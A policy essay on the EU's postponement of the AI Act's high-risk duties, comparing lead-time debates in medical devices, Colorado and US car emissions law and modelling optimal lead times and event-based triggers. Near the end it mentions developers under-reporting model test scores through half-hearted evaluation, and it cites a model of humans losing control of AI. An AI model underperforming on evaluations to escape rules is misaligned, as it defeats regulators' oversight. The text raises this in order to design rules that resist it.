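Governments were discussing a delay to the AI Act well before companies launched their best-known campaign for one. At a meeting of EU ministers on 5 June 2025, Czechia's deputy industry minister, Jan Kavalirek, proposed postponing everything not yet in force by two years, according to IAPP's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said it shouldn't rule out postponing some parts if standards and guidelines were late. Spain's digital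 minister, Oscar López Águeda, preferred "synchronizing our clocks" to a pause.

On 3 July the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, published a letter asking for a two-year "clock-stop" on the duties for high-risk systems and on those for general-purpose models, which were due in a month. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reports that the next day a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, ruled out any pause or grace period. The following week, civil society groups wrote to Virkkunen, warning against a delay without credible evidence that it was needed (Euronews, 2025).

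The duties for general-purpose models went ahead in August. In September Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, joined calls for a pause, Euronews (2025) reported. Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported that on 10 November the draft Omnibus still contained no change to the AI rules. Nine days later the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties by up to sixteen months for sensitive uses and up to a year for regulated products.

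The Commission could have proposed the new dates alone. Caroli (2025), who helped negotiate the AI Act for Parliament, argued in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that a separate amendment to the Act's dates could have passed in a couple of months. Caroli warned that combining the dates with more controversial changes risked missing the August 2026 deadline. Earlier in 2025, the EU had used a separate amendment to postpone its sustainability reporting rules, and the process took about seven weeks from proposal to publication.

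The AI proposal took eight months. The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026. Five days later, two parliamentary committees backed their own by 101 votes to 9. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council reached a deal on 7 May. The European Parliament reports that it approved the deal in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Official Journal published the regulation on 24 July, nine days before the original high-risk duties would have applied.

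This timetable was awkward for firms that took the original date seriously. If a provider of hiring software needed six months to comply, as the Commission's proposal implied, it had to start by early February 2026, before either Parliament or the Council had agreed its position on the delay. The provider could spend money to meet a deadline that would probably move, or wait and risk breaking the law in August.

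### The case for postponing

Supporters of postponement mostly pointed to delays in preparing standards and setting up authorities. In the Omnibus, the European Union says these delays made the compliance burden "heavier than expected". The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) says the new dates will help ensure that standards and other tools are ready before the duties apply.

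The lack of enforcement authorities was arguably the more serious problem. Caroli points out that firms can legally comply without harmonised standards, but governments can't enforce the Act without these authorities. Hanane Taidi, who heads an association of testing and certification companies, made a similar point to Armangau in *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027*. Many countries had missed the August 2025 deadline for designating authorities, which also held up the assessors. Keeping the original date would have penalised manufacturers for their governments' delays.

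Estimates of the cost to firms vary widely. According to Niestadt's (2026) European Parliament research briefing, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the Commission put the maximum cost for a company at €10,000 when it first proposed the AI Act. The Commission has since said that some costs could be higher. The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, which argues for postponement, puts the cost at €320,000 to €600,000 for a 50-person company making AI for a regulated product, plus up to €150,000 a year afterwards.

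Even if the magazine's figures are right, a delay saves much less than the full amount, because the firm still has to pay the initial cost later. At 8% a year, delaying a €600,000 payment by one year saves €48,000. The firm also avoids a year of running costs, which brings the total saving to just under €200,000. That is still a lot for a firm of 50 people.

The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses a combined €68 million to €204 million. The higher figure is nearly half of the €429.5 million a year that the Commission expected the whole AI proposal to save.

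Supporters also wanted legal certainty but disagreed about how to provide it. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted to link the duties to the availability of standards and official guidance, while the technology association CCIA Europe wanted fixed dates. Parliament's committees chose fixed dates for predictability, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. Fixed dates make planning easier only if firms believe the dates will hold.

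### The case against

Critics objected most strongly to the loss of protection. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which summarises a joint analysis by nine European organisations, notes that employers, police forces and public services are already using AI, although duties on risk management and human oversight do not yet apply. Peter Norwood of the campaign group Finance Watch told Armangau that a biased model could deny someone a loan without their knowledge. Discrimination and privacy laws already cover some of these cases, but they usually help only if the person finds out that something went wrong.

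There is no official estimate of how much harm the delay would cause, because the Commission considered the amendments technical and didn't carry out an impact assessment. Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) criticises the Commission for counting savings to business but not costs to anyone else. The Commission's highest estimate of the savings from the delay is worth about 45 cents per EU resident. Delaying the high-risk duties wouldn't have to cause much harm to outweigh that, but without an estimate of the harm, it's impossible to say whether it would.

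The Jacques Delors Centre also argues that firms that had already adapted may have to pay twice. This is probably an exaggeration for most high-risk systems. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) notes that the main obligations, such as risk management and technical documentation, haven't changed. A firm that prepared early has mostly lost a period of advantage over its competitors.

Machinery makers have a stronger complaint. The Omnibus took AI in machinery out of the direct scope of the high-risk rules, and the Commission may now set separate requirements under machinery law. A manufacturer that had built its compliance work around the AI Act prepared for duties that no longer apply to it in that form. Some of its records and tests will still be useful, but a competitor that did not prepare is no worse off for having waited.

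Raposo (2026) criticises the delay on different grounds in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, arguing that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus mostly postponed the requirements without fixing the Act's design. Standard-writers are trying to cover healthcare, policing and education with the same standards, so a standard that works in one field may be nearly meaningless in another. Assessors who understand both AI and a particular product are scarce, and postponing the deadline does not by itself produce more of them.

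Raposo gives good reason not to expect the delay to solve everything, but goes too far in treating the extra time as nearly worthless. The first harmonised standard came out a month after Raposo's article, and the Omnibus sets dates for missing guidance. A manufacturer that was waiting for those documents will be better off in 2028 than it would have been in 2027, though one that doesn't know which assessment procedure applies to its product may not be.

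Critics also worried about the precedent. AlgorithmWatch argues that if the EU reopens laws before they apply, powerful companies can treat the transition period as a second chance to weaken them. *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) cites campaigners' figures that put business groups at 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 and non-governmental organisations at 16%. These figures don't show that lobbying caused the delay, because the standards were in fact late.

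### When waiting pays

Suppose a firm can save €100,000 by waiting, provided the deadline moves. If the deadline holds and the firm isn't ready, it loses €300,000 in fines and missed sales. With p as the chance of an extension, waiting pays if:

p > loss if the deadline holds / (loss if it holds + saving if it moves)

The threshold here is 300,000 / 400,000, or 75%. A firm that thinks an extension is unlikely should prepare, but one that has just seen the government grant an extension after ruling it out may reasonably think another is more likely than it did before.

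The chance of an extension also depends on what other firms do. A regulator can fine one unprepared manufacturer, but it can hardly order most of a country's hospital equipment off the market. So if each firm expects the others to wait, each has a good reason to wait too, even without coordinating, and their unreadiness then becomes the argument for moving the date. If regulators also promise to be lenient, the loss from being late falls. If it falls from €300,000 to €100,000, waiting pays once the chance of an extension is above 50%.

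The opposite outcome is just as stable. If most firms prepare, the government has no reason to postpone, and a firm that waited is unprepared when the deadline arrives. This is why Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the European Parliament, thought the worst result would be for the EU to appear to give up after a little opposition. Zenner also said that before negotiators agreed to the AI Act's deadlines, they had heard warnings that the deadlines were too short. Setting a deadline that nobody can meet is a poor way for a government to build credibility, because it will almost certainly have to postpone.

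Virkkunen gave the most direct evidence that talk of delay affects preparation. In June 2025, five months before the Commission proposed a delay, Virkkunen said the discussion had already created uncertainty and made companies less willing to engage with the process. This was one official's impression, and Virkkunen said it while explaining that a postponement was possible.

Caroli noticed another incentive in the Commission's original plan to tie the high-risk duties to the standards. A company involved in writing the standards would have had a reason to delay them. Parliament and the Council removed that incentive by setting fixed dates. But a company that hopes for a second postponement can still benefit from late standards.

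### Medical devices

The EU has postponed its medical device rules more than once, which makes them the closest European test of this theory. It adopted the Medical Device Regulation in April 2017, to apply from May 2020. In April 2020, it delayed that date by a year because of the pandemic. Manufacturers with certificates under the old law could keep selling existing devices until May 2024 at the latest.

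In October 2022, five and a half years after adoption, many manufacturers were still far from ready. According to the Commission's proposal for the next extension, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications under the new regulation and issued 1,990 certificates. Nearly 23,000 old certificates were due to expire by May 2024, about three-quarters of them in the last five months of that period. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline for existing devices to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk.

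This looks like the cycle the theory predicts, but waiting for an extension was only part of the problem. Notified bodies needed approval under the new law before they could assess manufacturers, and there were too few of them. A manufacturer that applied late may have been hoping for a delay or struggling to find a body with time to take it on. In June 2022, national regulators issued a notice urging manufacturers not to leave applications to the end, so they evidently thought some could do more.

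The 2023 extension was harder to exploit than the earlier one. To qualify, a manufacturer generally had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and sign an agreement with it by 26 September. By late 2024 notified bodies had received well over 20,000 applications, more than twice as many as in October 2022, so preparation can continue despite a postponement. The condition probably helped, but it's unclear how much, because applications would also have risen if the EU had kept the original May 2024 deadline.

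The AI Omnibus gives providers of hiring software sixteen more months to comply, whether they have spent two years preparing or haven't started.

### Colorado's AI law

Firms in Colorado had reason from the start to doubt that the state's AI Act would take effect as written. When Governor Polis signed it in May 2024, he published a letter explaining his reservations and urging legislators to improve the Act before it took effect. They failed to agree on changes in their 2025 session, postponed the Act that August, and then replaced it before it applied.

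Firms that waited to comply with the 2024 Act turned out to be right, because its requirements changed. The Act would have required businesses that used high-risk AI to run a risk management programme and carry out regular impact assessments. Its replacement relies mainly on notices, explanations and human review. An employer that had listed its AI tools and asked suppliers how they worked can reuse most of that work, but one that had paid consultants for detailed impact assessments probably wasted some of its money.

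Firms' actual behavior is much harder to establish. There seems to be no public survey that asked the same Colorado businesses about their preparations before and after either change. Law firms kept advising clients to prepare, but this does not show that clients did so. The business groups' requests for more time in late 2026 do not show that firms had been waiting, because the attorney general's detailed rules were still in draft.

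Colorado legislators changed the content of the law as well as its date, and the change in content may matter more to a firm deciding whether to start complying. Early work keeps most of its value if only the date moves, but if the duties may change too, the firm should start with work that almost any version would require, such as finding out which AI tools it uses, and leave the expensive assessments until the text is settled.

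## How long should the lead time be when capability keeps growing?

A lead time is too long once another month of waiting would cause more harm than it saves firms in preparation costs. That point comes sooner if the harm grows during the wait. In a simple model, halving the time it takes for harm to double shortens the best lead time by only about a third. Legislators also have to consider what they might learn by waiting and which harms would be irreversible.

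### The lead-time test in American car law

Under section 202(a)(2) of the US Clean Air Act, as printed in govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, a new emission standard takes effect after the lead time the EPA finds necessary for the "development and application of the requisite technology". The agency must also consider the cost of complying within that period.

The EPA can set a standard before the technology to meet it exists. In 1980 the agency limited soot from diesel cars to 0.20 grams a mile from model year 1985. It was relying on the trap-oxidizer, a filter that periodically burns off the soot it has caught. The filter had to last 50,000 miles, but the most durable one reported to the EPA had lasted 12,800 miles of gentle driving. The EPA allowed two to two and a half years to finish the design and the same again to prepare for production. It thought 1984 was a realistic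 goal and added a year as a margin for error.

In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U. S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1981), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an EPA standard that relied on an unfinished device. General Motors had argued that no standard could rest on one. The court required the EPA to answer any theoretical objections, identify the main steps that remained, and give plausible reasons to think industry could finish each step in time.

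The court also noted that a long lead time makes a prediction less certain but easier to correct, because the agency can relax the standard before manufacturers commit to mass production. Relaxing it later does more damage. In an earlier case about 1975 models, the same court worried that this would penalise companies like Ford, which would already be building cleaner cars that performed worse on the road.

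For heavy trucks, Congress replaced this judgment with a fixed minimum. Manufacturers get at least four years of lead time, and the standard must then stay the same for at least three model years. An earlier version of the law also had a four-year minimum. In March 1985 the EPA, already years behind schedule, set a limit on nitrogen oxides for 1988 trucks, which gave manufacturers less than the required four years. The D.C. Circuit, in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Thomas* (1986), upheld the regulations except for the 1988 start date.

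A fixed four-year minimum would suit AI badly, but the flexible test is worth borrowing. Under that test, a regulator would have to say what firms still need to develop for each duty and how long each step should take. The test's one gap is that section 202(a)(2) doesn't require the agency to weigh the harm that continues during the lead time.

### A simple model

The model in this section is only an illustration, because nobody has measured its inputs for any AI law. It balances two costs over a lead time of T months.

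The first is the firms' adjustment cost, which Kaplow's argument against delay mostly sets aside. Complying immediately would cost them A, and waiting reduces this at a rate of k a month, so they pay A·e^(−kT). The other is the harm that the rule would have prevented. It starts at h a month and grows at a rate of g, so it reaches h·e^(gt) a month after t months. Adding up the harm over the whole lead time gives:

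total cost = A·e^(−kT) + h·(e^(gT) − 1)/g

If harm doesn't grow, the last term is simply hT.

Extending the lead time slightly saves adjustment cost at a rate of kA·e^(−kT) a month and adds harm at a rate of h·e^(gT) a month. The saving shrinks as T gets longer, while the added harm stays level or grows. The total is therefore lowest when the two are equal:

kA·e^(−kT) = h·e^(gT)

Dividing both sides by h·e^(−kT) gives kA/h = e^((k+g)T). Taking logarithms gives the best lead time:

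T* = ln(kA/h) / (k + g)

This applies if kA is greater than h. Otherwise even the first month of waiting does more harm than good, and the best lead time is zero.

Suppose that complying immediately would cost firms €80 million (A), that the harm starts at €1 million a month (h), and that k is 0.10. Waiting initially saves €8 million a month, so kA/h is 8. The growth rate g is ln 2 divided by the doubling time.

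| Growth in harm | g | Best lead time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.8 |
| Doubles every 7 months | 0.099 | 10.4 |
| Doubles every 3.6 months | 0.193 | 7.1 |

The two doubling times are METR's older and newer estimates for time horizons.

Halving the time it takes harm to double shortens the best lead time by only about a third. If harm doubles every 3.5 months instead of every 7, the best lead time falls from 10.4 months to 7.0, because the growth rate g doubles but k stays the same, so g + k rises by only 50%.

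Setting the lead time too long can be much more expensive than setting it too short. Suppose legislators assume that harm won't grow and choose 20.8 months, but harm doubles every 3.6 months. The total cost is then €289 million, instead of the €55 million it would have been with the best lead time. If they choose 7.1 months and harm doesn't grow, the total is €46 million instead of €31 million. The first mistake adds €235 million and the second about €16 million.

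This is a good reason to lean towards a shorter lead time when growth is uncertain, but it depends on the growth continuing. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth in time horizons would probably slow in 2026 or 2027. The model also leaves out useful products that firms might withdraw because they couldn't comply in time.

### What would justify current lead times?

The table uses the formula in reverse to show how large kA/h would have to be for some current and proposed lead times to be the best choice, keeping k at 0.10. A value of 10 means that, at first, waiting saves firms €10 for every €1 of harm it allows.

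| Lead time | Example | Harm doesn't grow | Doubles every 7 months | Doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | California's SB 53 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 12 months | New York's RAISE Act | 3.3 | 11 | 33 |
| 18 months | Most of the proposed SAFE AI Act | 6 | 36 | 190 |
| 42 months | EU duties for uses such as hiring | 67 | 4,300 | 220,000 |

A three-month lead time is easy to justify for a duty that firms can meet fairly cheaply. Justifying the 42 months for hiring tools would take savings 67 times as large as the harm, even if the harm didn't grow.

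The model is unfair to the EU in one respect, because it assumes that compliance costs fall smoothly. When firms are waiting for a technical standard, their costs may stay high for years and then fall suddenly when the standard comes out. If the standard is due in two months, waiting for it can be sensible even when the formula gives a date that has already passed. This justifies delaying only the duties that need the standard.

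### How fast does the harm grow?

Harm need not grow at the same rate as time horizons, because it depends on how people use the models. METR has found similar exponential trends in fields other than software, but those are also trends in what models can do.

The harm from a biased hiring tool probably depends more on how many applicants it screens than on the length of the tasks it can complete. If use doubles every two years and the bias stays the same, g is about 0.029 and the best lead time is 16 months. Harm from hacking might grow about as fast as time horizons, or more slowly if defenders use the same models to fix their software. Harm can even shrink if developers voluntarily improve their safeguards, in which case the best lead time under the formula is longer than it is for constant harm.

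Rules also go out of date during a long lead time. Suppose a rule could prevent all the harm on the day it is adopted, but that share halves every 14 months as the technology changes. If harm doubles every 3.6 months, the harm the rule could prevent grows at 0.143 a month instead of 0.193, so the best lead time rises from 7.1 months to 8.6.

The formula gives an ageing rule a later start date because an outdated rule prevents less harm, so delaying it does less harm. But the rule is also worth less overall, and legislators may do better to rewrite it than to wait for it.

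### What legislators might learn by waiting

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a problem now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, governments can change its course fairly easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people depend on the technology and changing it is expensive.

Waiting to act can be valuable if a government is likely to learn something that would change its decision. Economists call this option value. For example, suppose a government has to choose between two safety tests for AI models, and in a year it will know which one works. The useless test would prevent no harm. Firms would pay €40 million to introduce either test, and would have to pay again if the government picked the wrong one. Waiting a year is better if:

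chance of choosing wrongly × cost of starting again > chance of choosing correctly × harm prevented in the year

If each test has a 50% chance of being the right one, waiting is better when the right test would prevent less than €40 million of harm during the year. If the government is 90% sure which test is right, the threshold falls to about €4.4 million. Option value is therefore a good reason to delay a detailed technical requirement that experts dispute, but a poor reason to delay a duty to keep records, which would be useful under almost any later version of the law.

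A lead time gives legislators this benefit only if they correct the rule before firms spend money preparing for it. A firm that needs a year to prepare gains little from a correction made a month before the rule applies. The EU's postponement of the high-risk duties, for example, came too late for any firm that had already paid for its preparations.

Regulators get some information only after a rule takes effect. If a duty to report AI incidents is delayed, for example, they know less about those incidents when they write the next rule.

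### Harm that can't be undone

Irreversible harm strengthens the case for acting early, because a government can repeal a reporting duty it started too soon but can't take back a dangerous model once thousands of people have downloaded it.

The lead-time model can account for this if h includes all the future harm that each month of delay causes. Suppose the AI models released in the first month cause €1 million of harm a month for eight months, because nobody can withdraw them. That month of delay then causes €8 million of harm rather than €1 million. In the earlier example, kA/h falls from 8 to 1, and the best lead time is zero.

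Delay can also make compliance more expensive, as Collingridge feared. A company that has rebuilt its customer service around one AI system will find it harder to change than a company still choosing one. If growing dependence raises the cost of changing by as much each month as preparation reduces it, firms save nothing by waiting, and the best lead time is again zero.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that regulators should sometimes act before the evidence is complete, especially if a risk could spread quickly and exponentially. Its example is an AI system connected to critical infrastructure, where one failure could spread to other safety-critical systems. The argument is strongest for connected systems like these and much weaker as a reason to rush rules for a tool that one employer uses to sort CVs.

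### Economic models of when to restrict AI

Economists have mostly studied how fast society should adopt or develop AI, rather than how long a rule's lead time should be. Their results are still relevant to lead times because they show when waiting is valuable and what has to happen during the wait.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a new technology that can spread to every industry but may turn out to be disastrous. In the main example, the chance that a disaster will ever happen is 20%. If one is coming, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half the industries using the technology by then can't stop using it. The damage is one to five times what those industries produce with the technology.

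Each year without a disaster makes one less likely, so the best policy is to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%.

Faster progress makes slower adoption optimal in Acemoglu and Lensman's model because a more capable technology also does more damage if it goes wrong. This result depends on the damage being larger than the benefits, and in industries where the damage is smaller, faster progress makes quicker adoption optimal. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger as time passes, however widely they use the technology. If early use taught people how to use it safely, trying it in a few industries first could be better.

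The model does not support long lead times, because in it, society restricts the technology first and relaxes the limits as it learns. A lead time reverses that order by leaving firms unrestricted at first. The model also implies that people learn very little during a typical lead time. With the same figures, two years without a disaster would lower the estimated chance of one only from 20% to 18.4%.

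In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model people who learn about a technology both by waiting and by using it more. Learning through use is risky in this model because nobody can scale the technology back. They find that the best protection against the worst case is for the regulator to cap how far a firm can scale up in each period and adjust the cap as information arrives.

This result holds even if the firm knows more than the regulator and cares less about harm to others. But it requires the regulator to measure how far the firm has scaled up, which is easier for computing power than for the number of risky uses. The option value in this model comes from slowing the technology, since a firm that scales up slowly can still stop if bad news arrives. Delaying the rule gives up that option, because firms can keep scaling up until it applies.

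*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models how much a pause in AI development would reduce the risk of humans irreversibly losing control of AI. Its numbers are based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the paper's example, AI goes from automating software engineering to beating top experts at almost everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Other forecasters put the risk much lower.

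In Gan's model, a month's pause is worth:

safety knowledge gained in the month × danger still ahead − danger of waiting

A pause is very valuable at the start, when current models are fairly safe and nearly all the danger is ahead. A twelve-month pause that moves computing from capability research to safety research cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Late in the 18 months, pausing can make things worse, because the current model is already dangerous and there is little future danger for new knowledge to reduce.

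Pausing later is better only under particular conditions. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless, the best time to start the pause is about nine months in. Even then, pausing later reduces the chance of catastrophe by only three percentage points more than pausing immediately.

Three-quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months. If a government adopted a rule at the start with an 18-month lead time, the rule would take effect only as the period ended. With a 12-month lead time, it would take effect before those last three months, but it might still fail if firms did no safety research while they waited. To keep the monthly risk below Gan's ceiling, researchers would have to make the final model about 57 times safer, which would take at least 17 months even with all of a company's computing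 devoted to it. For rules like this, the date when firms start the safety research therefore matters more than the deadline for finishing it.

### Should small firms get longer?

A short lead time usually costs small firms more relative to their size. A €200,000 compliance project takes 2% of annual revenue at a company with sales of €10 million, but 0.002% at one with sales of €10 billion. A large firm can also move lawyers and engineers from other work, while a small one may have to hire consultants when other firms are hiring them too.

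For a similar reason, the Clean Air Act let the EPA allow small manufacturers' 1981 and 1982 cars to emit up to twice the normal limit of nitrogen oxides. To qualify, a manufacturer had to have made fewer than 300,000 cars in 1976, depend mainly on technology bought from other manufacturers, and lack the money and ability to develop its own.

American Motors later went to court because the EPA had let California apply stricter limits to its cars. The company said this took away the lead time Congress had given it, and the court reversed the EPA's decision, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1979).

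The same conditions fit many AI start-ups, which build products on another company's model and can't document its training themselves. They don't fit a small company that trains a dangerous model of its own, because the harm from a model doesn't depend on how many people its developer employs.

In the lead-time model, doubling the adjustment cost relative to the harm adds only ln 2/(k + g) to the best lead time. With k at 0.10, that is seven months if harm doesn't grow and 2.4 months if harm doubles every 3.6 months.

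A longer lead time also doesn't lower some costs, such as a fixed fee for an outside assessment. Governments can reduce those costs by charging small firms less or giving them free templates, without leaving the harm unregulated for longer.

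## Can a rule start in stages or on an event instead of on one date?

Yes, the AI Act already starts in stages, and in 2025 the Commission proposed starting the Act's high-risk duties on an event. The simplest improvement on a single date is to start each duty as soon as firms can reasonably meet it. Event triggers are harder to design because someone usually has an interest in when the event happens. They need a fixed date by which the duty starts even if the event hasn't happened.

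### Different dates for different duties

When a law has one start date, the duty that takes longest to prepare for delays all the others. Suppose a law contains four duties that take 1, 3, 12 and 24 months to prepare for. With a single date, all four start after 24 months. With separate dates, they start after 10 months on average, and everyone still has enough time to prepare.

Early duties can also improve later ones. The European Union notes in the Omnibus that experience with the parts of the AI Act that already apply can inform the rest. Incident reports are probably the best example, since regulators can learn from them what goes wrong before the more expensive engineering requirements are final.

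Some of the earliest duties should fall on the government. When the EU postponed the high-risk rules, it did not postpone Article 6(5), which requires the Commission to publish guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Firms need to know this before they can start on anything else.

Staging fails when an early duty depends on a later one. An employer can't reliably tell applicants that it uses a high-risk tool if the vendor doesn't have to classify the tool until a year later. Several dates are also harder to follow than one. PPC Land's *EU Parliament committee backs AI Act delay with fixed 2027 deadline* (2026), a detailed article for the advertising industry, swaps the two original high-risk deadlines.

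### Duties before penalties

Providers of general-purpose models had duties under the AI Act for a year before the Commission could fine them. The Commission needed part of that year to prepare for enforcement. On 12 March 2026, more than seven months after the duties began, it published draft rules on how it would investigate and fine providers, and it took comments until 9 April, according to PPC Land.

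Delaying penalties works well for duties whose details are unclear at first. A provider can publish a summary of its training data, learn that the Commission wanted more detail, and revise the summary without being fined. Delay works much less well for bans, because the banned conduct may continue during the year without penalties.

If a duty applies before its penalties do, firms may treat the enforcement date as the real deadline. A legislature could discourage this by backdating penalties, but only for firms still in breach when enforcement begins. Suppose the fine is €1.5 million for each month of breach. A firm that complies by the end of a penalty-free year pays nothing. One that complies a month late pays for thirteen months, or €19.5 million, instead of the €1.5 million it would owe without backdating. Firms still get time to correct honest mistakes, but they risk a large fine if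 they ignore the duty for the whole year.

Regulators can also be lenient case by case after the enforcement date. The Omnibus gives the AI Office a way to do this for the AI systems it supervises. Before the office decides that a company has broken the rules, it has to send the company its preliminary findings. The company can then offer commitments, which the office can make binding instead of issuing a fine. If the company breaks those commitments, the office can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. A regulator with these powers has less need for a long penalty-free period, because it can reserve leniency for companies that cooperate.

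### Waiting for an event

Under the Commission's 2025 proposal, the high-risk duties would have started after it confirmed that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available, in the wording that William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) reproduces. These measures included harmonised standards, but also alternatives such as the Commission's own guidelines. For sensitive uses such as hiring, the start date was:

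start = the earlier of (Commission's decision + 6 months) and 2 December 2027

For regulated products, the duties would have started 12 months after the Commission's decision, and no later than 2 August 2028. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* stresses that this decision was the trigger, so the duties wouldn't have started automatically when the standards came out.

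The proposal was meant to keep firms from having to comply before they had usable instructions, but the backstop meant it couldn't guarantee this. If the Commission had made no decision by 2 June 2027, the duties for hiring tools would have started in December 2027 whether or not the standards were ready. Without a backstop, late standards could have postponed the duties indefinitely. According to Niestadt, two telecoms associations, Connect Europe and GSMA, wanted the duties to start a year after the harmonised standards were in place.

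Parliament and the Council both replaced the trigger with fixed dates. According to Inside Privacy's *MEPs adopt joint position on proposed Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they did so because both worried that firms wouldn't know when the rules would take effect. The EU's data protection authorities had also asked whether a moveable deadline would undermine legal certainty, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* objected that the Commission could move the deadlines again.

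That last objection is overstated, because the Commission couldn't have delayed the duties past the backstop dates. Parliament and the Council chose those same dates as the fixed start dates, so firms got certainty and the longest wait that the proposal allowed.

In 2025 the committee drafting the standards indicated that the full set might not be available before December 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*. If the Commission had confirmed them at the end of that month, the duties would have started about five months earlier for sensitive uses, and seven months earlier for products, than under the fixed dates. Only one harmonised standard was out by October 2026, so the Commission probably would not have made its decision that early unless it had decided that its guidelines were enough.

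Companies with staff on the drafting committee could have delayed the trigger by slowing the standards, as Caroli warned. Companies and governments could also have lobbied the Commission to wait, since it would have decided what was "adequate". But the backstop limited how much time they could gain. In the example above, stalling would have gained them five to seven months, whereas without a backstop it could have gained them years.

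An event trigger works best if the regulated firms can't control the event and anyone can see whether it has happened. For example, a testing duty could start three months after the third independent laboratory opens. The government should also have a second way to meet the condition, such as opening a laboratory itself.

Meeting the EU's fixed dates still depends on guidance and other support from the Commission. Under the recitals to the Omnibus, the Commission should have this support in place "in due time", but the duties start on the same dates even if it doesn't. The EU postponed the original dates largely because similar support was late.

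### Starting at a level of capability or compute

A duty can also start when a model reaches a certain size or ability. The AI Act's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations determines which developers have the stricter duties and, for a growing developer, when those duties start. If a developer's largest training run is a tenth of the threshold and grows fourfold each year, it will reach the threshold in about 20 months.

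Compute is convenient because a developer can estimate it before training begins, so there is time to prepare. But a fixed threshold becomes outdated in two ways:

- As computers get cheaper, ordinary models cross it, and the stricter duties cover developers that are no longer near the frontier.
- As training methods improve, more capable models stay below it. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, then after two years a developer can match an old 10^25 model with an eighth of the compute.

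Euronews reported that CCIA, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, called the threshold "outdated" and wanted the Omnibus to raise it. Raising it would address the first problem but make the second worse. It would also remove duties from some developers, which is presumably one reason CCIA wants the change.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, but Parliament and the Council have the usual three to six months to object. Either can also revoke this power at any time. Six months is fast for legislation, but at METR's faster estimate, time horizons would more than triple in that time.

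A capability threshold is closer to what legislators care about. It also adjusts to the pace of progress, because the duty starts sooner if models improve faster than expected. Firms still need time to prepare after the trigger, so the threshold has to be lower than the level at which models become dangerous:

trigger level = danger level / 2^(L/d)

Here L is the preparation time and d is the doubling time. Suppose legislators think hacking tools become too dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, and firms need six months to prepare. The trigger should then be about 50 hours if horizons double every 3.6 months, or about 88 hours if they double every seven months. The 160-hour figure is invented, and nobody has established the real danger level.

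Measurement errors also move the start date. In a reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found that time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, so an error of this size would start the duty about four months too early or too late at the faster pace, and more than eight months at the slower one.

A developer whose model scores just above the threshold would have a strong motive to dispute the test, and the objection could have merit. METR's estimate of GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% when METR revised its tasks, though the model hadn't changed. Legislators can reduce such disputes by naming the test and the body that runs it before anyone knows which models will score above the threshold.

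The bigger problem is that developers usually know more about their models than regulators do. A developer could report a low score after making little effort to get the model to perform well. It could also count its training compute favourably, for example by leaving out the compute it spent on an earlier model whose outputs it used as training data. Fines for false information help with plain lies but not with half-hearted testing, so a regulator also needs to run some tests itself or pay someone independent to do so.

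Combining a compute threshold with a threshold based on test results avoids some of the problems of using either alone. A fairly low compute threshold could require only that developers register a model and let an outside body test it. The test results would then determine whether the expensive duties apply. If the compute threshold were set too low, developers would only have some extra paperwork. Because an outside body would run the tests, a developer could no longer escape the main duties just by reporting a low score.

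### An exemption cut-off in the past

If a rule exempts whatever exists on a future date, firms can rush out more products before then. A government can prevent this by choosing a date that has already passed. *Allocation and Uncertainty* (Nash 2009, *Ecology Law Quarterly*) calls this retrospective allocation.

When American fishery regulators introduce quotas, they sometimes base each quota on how much fish its holder legally landed in the years before the regulation. If they used the current year's catch, people would fish harder to get a bigger quota, just as the government was trying to protect the fish.

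Nash presents this as a caveat to legal transitions theory, which generally favours making firms anticipate new laws. The two ideas are compatible. Anticipation is useful when a firm expects a duty and may make a safer product, but wasteful when it expects an exemption and may rush out an unsafe one.

The EU could have used a past cut-off when it postponed the high-risk duties, exempting only systems already on the market on 19 November 2025, when the Commission proposed the delay. Assuming vendors released systems at a steady rate from August 2024, the exemption would have covered about 16 months of releases, compared with 40 under the actual cut-off for sensitive uses. Vendors that launched a hiring tool in 2026 would still have had until December 2027 to make it comply. They also couldn't have exempted all later copies by selling one just before the cut-off.

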